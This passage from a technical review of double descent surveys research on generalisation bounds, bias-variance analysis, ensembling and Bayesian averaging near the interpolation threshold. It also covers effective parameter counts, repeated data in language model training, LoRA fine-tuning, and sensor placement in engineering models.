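If *p* is one in a million and ε is 5%, 400 examples bring the bound below 0.2%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so making a network larger affects the guarantee only by changing *p*, which tends to be relatively large for simple functions.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a stronger result for a student network that learns from a teacher network without label noise. Each training example adds one equation that the student's weights must satisfy, which typically removes one dimension from the set of fits. The weights that reproduce the teacher exactly satisfy every equation, so that set never shrinks. Once there are enough examples, the other fits form a set of lower dimension, and a random fit matches the teacher with probability 1. The number of examples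 needed is at most

(dimension of weight space) − (dimension of the set that reproduces the teacher) + 1

A wider student has more weights, but also more ways to reproduce the teacher. For a teacher with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, a student of width *m* needs at most *m* + 57 examples:

| Student's hidden units | Student's weights | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 62 |
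| 100 | 1,201 | 157 |
| 1,000 | 12,001 | 1,057 |

The bound rises with width, but much more slowly than the number of weights. A student the same size as the teacher needs more examples than it has weights, while a wide student needs far fewer examples than it has weights.

For deep linear networks, the bound is the number of weights in the teacher plus one, whatever the student's width or depth. Eleven examples in general position determine a linear function of 10 inputs with a constant term. The teacher has at least 11 weights per output of its first layer, so the bound is always more than 11 examples, and every exact fit to that many examples must be correct.

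The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU units, and it doesn't apply to noisy labels, which produce the tallest peaks. Yoshida and colleagues tested it by randomly sampling deep linear networks and by training LeNets on MNIST with Adam, and the test losses were consistent with the bounds. They used Adam for the LeNets because random sampling would have taken too much computation, though a gradient-free search gave largely similar results.

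Width can also hurt random fits in matrix factorisation, a common test case for theory in which a product of several matrices has to match an unknown matrix from limited data. Theorists have proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent does better than guessing. Guess and Check improves with more matrices in the product, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein saw in LeNets. The effect of width and depth on a typical fit evidently depends on the problem.

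### How much trained networks disagree

Near the threshold, where nobody can sample fits at random, researchers have compared trained networks with one another. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, did this by splitting the test error into two parts. If f_T is the network trained on the random training set *T*, and f̄ is the average prediction over many such sets, then

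average of ‖y − f_T(x)‖² = average of ‖y − f̄(x)‖² + average of ‖f_T(x) − f̄(x)‖²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many networks. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual networks differ from the average.

To estimate the variance, Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained a ResNet34 on each half, using the squared loss and weight decay. Half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance. They did this for three random splits at each width.

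The bias fell steadily as the networks widened, while the variance rose and then fell. With the original labels, the bias was much larger than the variance, so total error fell throughout. Label noise increased the variance until its peak caused double descent in the total error. The same pattern held for other architectures and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Deeper networks had lower bias and slightly higher variance.

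This account explains why the peak is so sensitive to label noise, but not why the variance has a hump. Yang and colleagues calculated such a hump exactly for a two-layer linear network with *d* inputs, *p* hidden units and a random first layer, trained with a very small weight penalty and unlimited data per input dimension.

| *p*/*d* | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
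| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance is highest when there are half as many hidden units as inputs, far from any interpolation threshold. With unlimited data, all of it must come from the random first layer. A hump in the variance therefore doesn't prove that networks have difficulty fitting their data, and the hump in real networks could have more than one cause.

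### Output size and ensembles near the threshold

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, connected the disagreement directly to the threshold. They trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using the reduced MNIST task from the jamming experiments with 10,000 training images. At each network size, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights.

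Both the size of the output function and its variance between runs peaked at the threshold N*. Their explanation for the large outputs uses the margin in the hinge loss. A network can always clear the margin by scaling up its output, provided it gets all the signs right. Just above N*, it can get them right only by a tiny amount relative to the typical size of its output. The closer *N* is to N*, the more it has to scale up, which gives

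‖f‖ ∼ 1/(N − N*)

Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the size of the output, and differences between runs grow with it. Limited training time keeps the output finite. The fitted weights of the linear model also diverge at *d* = *n*, but with a different power law.

Far above the threshold, the variation comes from the random starting weights. A layer with *h* units averages over *h* random quantities, so its behaviour varies between runs by about 1/√h. Since *N* grows like h², this is N^(−1/4). Small shifts of the decision boundary in random directions cancel to first order, so the extra test error grows with the square of the shift, or N^(−1/2). With a correction term, the formula fitted to the MNIST results is

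test error = 0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4)

This gives 6.9% at 10,000 weights, 5.9% at a million, and 5.4% in the limit. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), a later review of this line of work, reports the same N^(−1/4) scaling both for lazy training and for networks that learn features.

If the slow second descent is only a loss of random variation, averaging should achieve the same thing at a fixed size. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of all 20 networks, test error beyond N* was nearly flat. The best averages came from networks slightly larger than N*, and they were slightly better than averages of very wide networks. The effect was stronger for CNNs on CIFAR-10, where the threshold was at about 28 filters per layer:

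| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, 40 to 64 filters | 67–72% |
| Average of 20 networks, 40 to 64 filters | 80.5–80.7% |
| One very wide network | about 77.5% |

Averaging 20 networks was not enough very close to the threshold, because their outputs varied too much. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that combining several networks helped most near the threshold.

If every network satisfies the margin on every training example, so does their average. The result therefore concerns explanations (c) and (d) rather than a failure to fit. But the average of 20 networks is equivalent to one network 20 times as wide, with no connections between the 20 parts. The result shows that a good fit exists at that larger size, and that much of each small network's error is specific to that network. It doesn't show that any single small network could fit the data and do as well as the average.

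### A sampler without a pronounced peak

Cheng and Spiegel put the gap between one network and an average at the centre of their explanation. They work with the Bayes predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible weight settings. Each setting counts in proportion to its probability under a prior, a distribution chosen in advance, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the training labels. They prove that the excess test loss of the single best-fitting network, meaning its loss beyond the unavoidable part, is at most the sum of four terms:

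- **Approximation and shift** compares the network's excess loss on the real data with its excess loss on data from the closest distribution that a network of that size can represent.
- **Batch regret** is the extra loss that even the best possible predictor incurs in the worst case, because it has to learn from the data which network generated them.
- **Prior cost** is the additional worst-case loss from using the chosen prior instead of the best one.
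- **The gap between the single network and the Bayes predictor** is how much worse the best-fitting network does, again in the worst case.

Batch regret can never fall when a larger network contains the smaller one, so it can't produce the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel think the gap produces it. They illustrate this with a model that divides an interval into bins and estimates a probability for each bin, using 64 examples in total. With few bins, each has plenty of data. With very many, most are empty and default to one half. The gap peaks in between, where many bins hold a single example and the model makes a confident prediction from it.

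For real networks, Cheng and Spiegel used the CNNs from their size sweep on CIFAR-10, with 20% or all of the labels random. At each width, they compared SGD with an approximation of the Bayes predictor from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD adds a pull towards the prior and a carefully scaled amount of random noise to each SGD step. If run for long enough, it samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. They did eight independent runs of 200,000 steps each and averaged the predictions of ten networks from the second half of each run.

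With 20% random labels, SGD had a pronounced peak but the SGLD average did not. With entirely random labels, the approximation term is zero because a network of any width can give every class equal probability. At width *k* = 14, the SGLD average's test loss was 2.30 nats, the loss from equal probabilities. SGD's was 8.66 nats, which corresponds to giving the actual label a typical probability of about 1 in 6,000.

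The difference could come from averaging or from the sampler, so Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary SGD networks. With 20% random labels, averages of 32 or more networks had no peak in test error over the widths tested. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it. Averaging alone therefore explains some of the difference, but a peak remains unless many more networks are averaged.

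They also ran the sampler for twice as many steps, and separately with a smaller step size, and the average's loss changed by at most 0.019 nats. These checks don't establish that the sampler had converged. The theorem gives only an upper bound, and they didn't measure its worst-case terms. In a similar experiment on MNIST, random forests had a peak, and a Bayesian average of tree models had a much smaller loss near the threshold.

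### Whether the sampled networks fit the labels

The networks trained with SGD fitted the random labels almost perfectly at the peak, and an average of such networks fits them too. The SGLD average is a fair comparison for explanations (c) and (d) only if the networks in it also fitted the labels, and their test loss suggests that they did not.

If each of the eight runs had produced a network that was certain about every new image, its choices would have been random, since the labels are random. For 43% of the images, none of the eight would have chosen the actual label, and the loss would have been enormous. Even averaging 80 such independent networks would leave the probabilities off by about a third of their value, whereas a loss of 2.303 requires the average to be within about 5% of equal probabilities. So the individual networks must have given nearly equal probabilities to every class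 on new images. A network could in principle memorise 50,000 random labels and still do this everywhere else, but the SGD networks of that width were confidently wrong, and the CNNs that Gamba and colleagues measured near the threshold changed their predictions abruptly around the training images.

The Bayesian weighting also makes a fit to random labels unlikely at this width. Fitting them all would improve the total log-probability of the training labels by about 50,000 × 2.30 = 115,000 nats. If the CNN has the same layers as in the earlier size sweeps, it has about 76,000 weights at *k* = 14, so the improvement is 1.5 nats per weight. Fits can therefore dominate the Bayes predictor only if they leave each weight, on average, at least about a fifth of its range under the prior. A network that can barely fit its data probably has to set its weights much more precisely than that, in which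 case the fits occupy too little volume and have almost no effect on the Bayes predictor.

The sampler therefore changes two things at once, averaging many networks and fitting the training labels much less closely. Weight decay and early stopping also remove the peak by giving up the exact fit. The result shows that networks of the critical size can avoid the peak, but not that they can do so while fitting the data.

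In Cheng and Spiegel's formula, β multiplies the training loss, and the experiments used β = 1. A larger β would make the sampler favour weights that fit every label. If single networks sampled that way did much better than networks trained with SGD to the same training loss, explanation (c) would account for much of the peak. If they did as badly, that would favour (d).

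## Whether the peak appears in models people use

Researchers usually produce the peak on purpose, with noisy labels, thousands of epochs and no weight decay. Some critics argue that it comes from measuring a model's size by counting its parameters. Others accept that it is real but say it rarely occurs in models trained for practical use.

### Two ways of adding parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks. One of them used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label of the training examples in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by allowing a single tree more leaves. More leaves stop being useful once the tree fits its training data, so from then on they added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown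 trees. Test error peaked at the point where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

Curth and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 MNIST digits, varying the number of trees and the number of leaves separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error either followed the usual U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off as the trees gained leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees never raised test error. An earlier switch from adding leaves to adding trees moved the peak or removed it. Boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, gave similar results.

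Adding features to a linear regression has a different effect on each side of the threshold. Below it, each new feature adds one more weight to fit to the labels. Curth and colleagues prove that above it, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on *n* new features, which are combinations of the original ones calculated from the inputs alone. The number of weights fitted to the labels therefore stays at *n*, and further features just improve the combinations. When Curth and colleagues controlled the two effects separately, they could move the peak, create several peaks, or get a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly.

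The peak in the tree experiments therefore depends on when the experimenter changes the procedure. But in the linear case, the minimum-norm solution causes this change automatically at *d* = *n*.

### Counting effective parameters

All of these methods predict a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) yᵢ, where the weights sᵢ(x) depend on the input. Curth and colleagues use these weights to define a model's size:

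effective parameters = n × (average over inputs x of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)²)

Averaging the labels of the *k* nearest of *n* training examples gives an effective parameter count of *n*/*k*. For linear regression with fewer features than examples, the count averaged over the training inputs equals the number of features. Once a linear model interpolates, it returns each training input's own label, so this average stays at *n* however many features there are. On new inputs, the count can fall as features are added.

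For Gaussian features, the count on new inputs is *n* times the factor that multiplies the noise in the formulas of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. The table shows the result for their example with 40 training examples, where features are added in random order.

| Features used | Effective parameters on new inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 1.40 |
| 38 | 1,520 | 26 |
| 42 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 60 | 84 | 1.57 |
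| 80 | 41 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.67 |

Plotting error against effective parameters moves the models near the threshold to the far right, and the second descent disappears. Curth and colleagues found the same for trees, boosting and regression on MNIST, where the curves folded back into a U shape. The effective count does not determine the error, though. The models with 14 and 100 features have similar effective counts, but the 14-feature model has twice the error because it lacks most of the features that matter.

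The folding also comes partly from how the effective count is defined. In linear regression, the error due to noise equals the noise variance times the effective count divided by *n*, so a model that amplifies noise has a high count. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) remarks that, by construction, such measures never show double descent. The model with 38 features is just as bad on the new horizontal axis. The question becomes why 38 weights can amplify noise as much as 1,520 would, and the answer is still the small singular values.

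The distinction between old and new inputs helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent. Much of the classical theory concerns how well a model predicts fresh labels for the inputs it was trained on. All models that interpolate the same data make identical predictions on those inputs, so their error there can't fall as they grow.

### Effective size in neural networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and widening a network involves no obvious switch from one kind of growth to another. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* points out that the MNIST sweep of Belkin and colleagues did include a switch, from reused to random starting weights, and suggests that this switch may have caused the second descent. But the peak remained when Belkin and colleagues used random starting weights at every size, and Nakkiran and colleagues trained all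 the networks within each sweep the same way.

The idea that wide networks are effectively smaller has more support. In the same 2026 work, test error peaks when plotted against the number of hidden units, but the peak disappears when error is plotted against a complexity measure based on the similarity of the network's features, because this complexity eventually falls as networks grow. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports the same effect in deep learning, using an approximation of training to calculate the effective number of parameters.

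Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, proposed a measure that needs only the training data. It uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian of the training loss and a positive constant *z*:

effective dimensionality = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

A sharply curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat one almost 0, so the sum roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. In ResNet18s of different widths trained on CIFAR-100, the sum tracked test loss closely once training loss was near zero. Test loss showed double descent with the original labels, but test error showed it only when 20% of the labels were corrupted. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, had found a peak in test error with the same architecture and clean labels.

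Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality can't explain the peak in linear regression, because it doesn't fall beyond the threshold. A short calculation supports them when *z* is fixed. Adding a feature with values *v* on the training examples adds vvᵀ to the matrix XXᵀ, whose non-zero eigenvalues are those of the Hessian up to a constant factor. This can't lower any eigenvalue, so effective dimensionality can't fall. However, Maddox and colleagues report a linear example in which it falls along with the test error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* attributes such a fall to the signal spreading over more weights, so that the data determine each one less strongly. Whether effective dimensionality falls presumably depends on how the features or *z* are scaled as the model grows.

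Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, measured the effective size of small networks. They trained networks with 2 to 10 hidden units on 200 examples with random yes-or-no labels, flipped some of the labels, retrained, and recorded how far the predictions for those examples moved. The sum of these sensitivities over all examples is the generalised degrees of freedom, which is 200 for a network that always fits every label.

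A network with 41 weights scored 3.7 because its two binary inputs have only four possible combinations. With eight continuous inputs, a network with 21 weights scored 36 and one with 101 weights scored 178. Making a weak weight decay penalty ten times as strong lowered the score of a network with 41 weights and two continuous inputs from 39 to 6.6. So the number of weights can greatly overstate or understate a network's size. Zhou and Landsittel did not test for double descent, and this score couldn't reveal a second descent, since all interpolating networks score the same.

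### Why large language models stay below the threshold

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent rarely appears in real applications. They cite studies of language models by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and of vision transformers by Zhai and colleagues (2022). These studies compared models of many sizes and generally found no peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar think regularisation may be the reason, since practitioners routinely use it and it is known to remove the peak. They value the research, which led, for example, to Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-by-layer step sizes, but doubt that anyone needs an explanation of double descent for its own sake.

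Language models avoid the peak for a simpler reason, which is that they are usually trained on far more text than they can memorise. A widely used rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is to train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. In its experiments on random strings of bits, double descent began exactly where the dataset exceeded this capacity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token would have to memorise about 58 bits per parameter to fit its training text exactly, roughly 16 times its estimated capacity.

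Most large language models are trained on each text only about once. In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss is in effect a test loss, and the model cannot fit a particular text over many steps. In Nakkiran and colleagues' terms, the effective model complexity of this training procedure is far smaller than the corpus, even if the model has hundreds of billions of weights.

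A smaller language model of this kind does worse on its training text too. Explanation (c), a poor choice among the weights that fit the data, therefore doesn't apply, and the difference comes from an optimisation failure or a lack of capacity. The missing peak is also little evidence about what causes the peak elsewhere, because all four explanations are compatible with a smooth curve in models that never approach the threshold or are regularised enough to avoid an exact fit. Finding no peak in a network taken through its threshold with noisy labels, long training and no penalty would count against the usual explanations. The scaling studies do establish that developers of these models rarely get worse results because of the peak.

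*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* seems to take the opposite view, calling double descent universal and listing large language models among the examples. But its claim covers only training that reuses a finite dataset, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Developers increasingly train on the same text several times. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to their having exhausted the high-quality public text. By the arithmetic above, if a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, the text would be small enough to memorise only if those tokens came from about 16 passes over it. With four passes, the text would still be about four times too large.

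### Repeated text

A model can reach the threshold on a small part of its data while staying far below it on the rest. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained language models on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset and the number of repeats, and tested the models on text that contained none of the repeated data.

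Repeated data raised the test loss of a model with 800 million parameters most when 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times. The loss was then nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, did much less harm. The harm was greatest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. With 90% of the tokens repeated, test loss fell, rose and fell again within a single run. With 50% repeated, it had a long plateau instead of a rise.

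Hernandez and colleagues attribute the damage to the training objective, because memorising repeats can lower the average loss even if it makes other predictions worse. Suppose a tenth of the training data is repeats, and memorising them lowers their loss from 2.0 to 0 but raises the loss on everything else from 2.0 to 2.2. The average falls from 2.0 to 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. Models trained without repeats show that weights of the same size can predict new text better, but those weights have a higher training loss on the data with repeats, so this is not an optimisation failure. The model's ability to copy suffered most. With 3% repeated tokens, the worst case reduced test performance by no more than removing 15% of the parameters would, but made the model as bad at continuing a repeated paragraph as a model a third of its size.

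The effect also changes how much performance is lost by shrinking a model. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about 0.55 times their size trained without repeats, and a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. Going from a billion to 100 million parameters therefore reduced performance as much as shrinking a model about 14 times would without repeats. The threshold adds a penalty to a curve that still improves with size.

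Hernandez and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, which gave the small ones far more text per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters and scaled the amount of text to the size of the model. With the same 10% share of repeats, test loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so offsetting even a small increase takes much more compute. At the worst setting, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats on two thirds of the compute. That estimate relies on a scaling curve fitted to six points, so it is less certain than the peak itself.

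The number of repeats that did the most damage fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks where memorising the repeats uses a large share of the model's capacity. But at 3.6 bits per parameter, the repeated text in their worst case would fill only about a tenth of the model, and it would fill less than 2% of Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model. Either memorising text takes much more capacity than memorising random bits, or running out of capacity is not the main problem.

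Chudnovsky and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on linear regression. In their setup, the labels contain no noise, but the model sees only some of the features that determine them, and some training examples appear many times. Linear regression produces the same kind of peak under these conditions, so the peak doesn't require a Transformer. An example that appears 100 times counts 100 times in the loss, which pulls the weights towards reproducing the part of its label that comes from the missing features. Missing features had the same role in the linear models of Belkin, Hsu and Xu.

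### Small datasets and fine-tuning

Training on a small dataset involves many passes through it. The translation Transformers of Nakkiran and colleagues, trained on thousands of samples, had a clear peak. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained language models of many widths on Shakespeare's plays, about 302,000 tokens. After 21 or more epochs, test loss rose as the models approached the threshold but never clearly fell again. When they stopped each model at its best epoch, there was no peak at all.

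Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the pronounced second descent seen in image classifiers may not carry over to language generation. The data may also explain the difference. The next word in a play is often unpredictable, so fitting the text exactly means memorising a great deal that doesn't help with new text, much like fitting heavy label noise.

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task, often with only a few thousand examples, so the model can easily fit them exactly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains fewer parameters, freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product *BA* of two thin trainable matrices. Their shared dimension, the rank, sets the capacity. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with 20% of the labels wrong.

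| What Ma trained | Projection weights, relative to full training | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.007 | 1.57 |
| Rank 64 | 0.44 | 2.10 |
| Rank 192 | 1.33 | 2.07 |
| Rank 768 | 5.33 | 1.95 |
| Full training of the same layers | 1 | 1.98 |

The model reached 99% training accuracy between ranks 16 and 24, and test loss peaked at rank 64. Doubling the training time moved the peak to rank 32. Labels with real human errors produced an even higher peak, while clean labels produced only a mild rise. A language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 news items with 20% wrong labels, also had a peak and a second descent. One of the four vision models had no peak, only a steady rise. Choosing a rank past the peak would have been a poor strategy for DeiT-Tiny, because rank 1 gave the lowest loss.

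From rank 192 upwards, LoRA can make any change to these layers that full training can, so a difference in test loss can't come from a lack of capacity. Yet at rank 192, LoRA's test loss was 0.09 higher than full training's. Ma then froze the matrix *A* at rank 384 and varied its condition number, which doesn't affect what the model can express. Increasing the condition number from 1 to 5 raised the test loss by 0.065. The difference vanished when Ma applied the optimiser's steps to the product *BA* instead of to *B* alone.

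So at a fixed capacity, the way gradient descent moves through the weights affects how good the result is. This is close to explanation (c), but the runs may also have differed in how closely they fitted the wrong labels. Across 175 runs, lower training loss usually went with higher test loss (rank correlation −0.86).

Ordinary tuning removed most of the peak. When Ma chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time using clean held-out images, the rise from rank 1 to the peak shrank from 0.53 to 0.16. Every model chosen this way had stopped training before it fitted its training set. This supports Jeffares and van der Schaar's view that practitioners who tune their models rarely see the peak.

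### Engineering models at the threshold

Some engineering methods put the model at the threshold by design. Reduced-order models describe a system, such as an ocean or a fluid, with a few typical patterns, and save time by measuring it at only a few locations. Common methods use exactly as many locations as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst choice.

When sea surface temperature was reconstructed from 100 patterns without a penalty, the error was about ten times the natural variation in the data with 100 carefully placed sensors, and more than a hundred times with 100 randomly placed ones. The documentation of PySensors, a popular package for choosing sensor locations, already included a plot with such a spike in error, but nobody had discussed it as a phenomenon of its own.

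Careful placement delays the spike but can't prevent it. Each sensor measures one combination of the 100 patterns, and real locations never give 100 fully independent combinations, so the last few sensors nearly repeat what the others measure. Poor placement can cause the spike much earlier. In the random layout, the 24th sensor was in a spot where the patterns hardly vary, and the error jumped as soon as Klishin and colleagues added it.

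Using fewer sensors with a penalty reduced the error and the computing time. These reconstructions are computed directly with matrix algebra, so gradient descent does not contribute to this peak.
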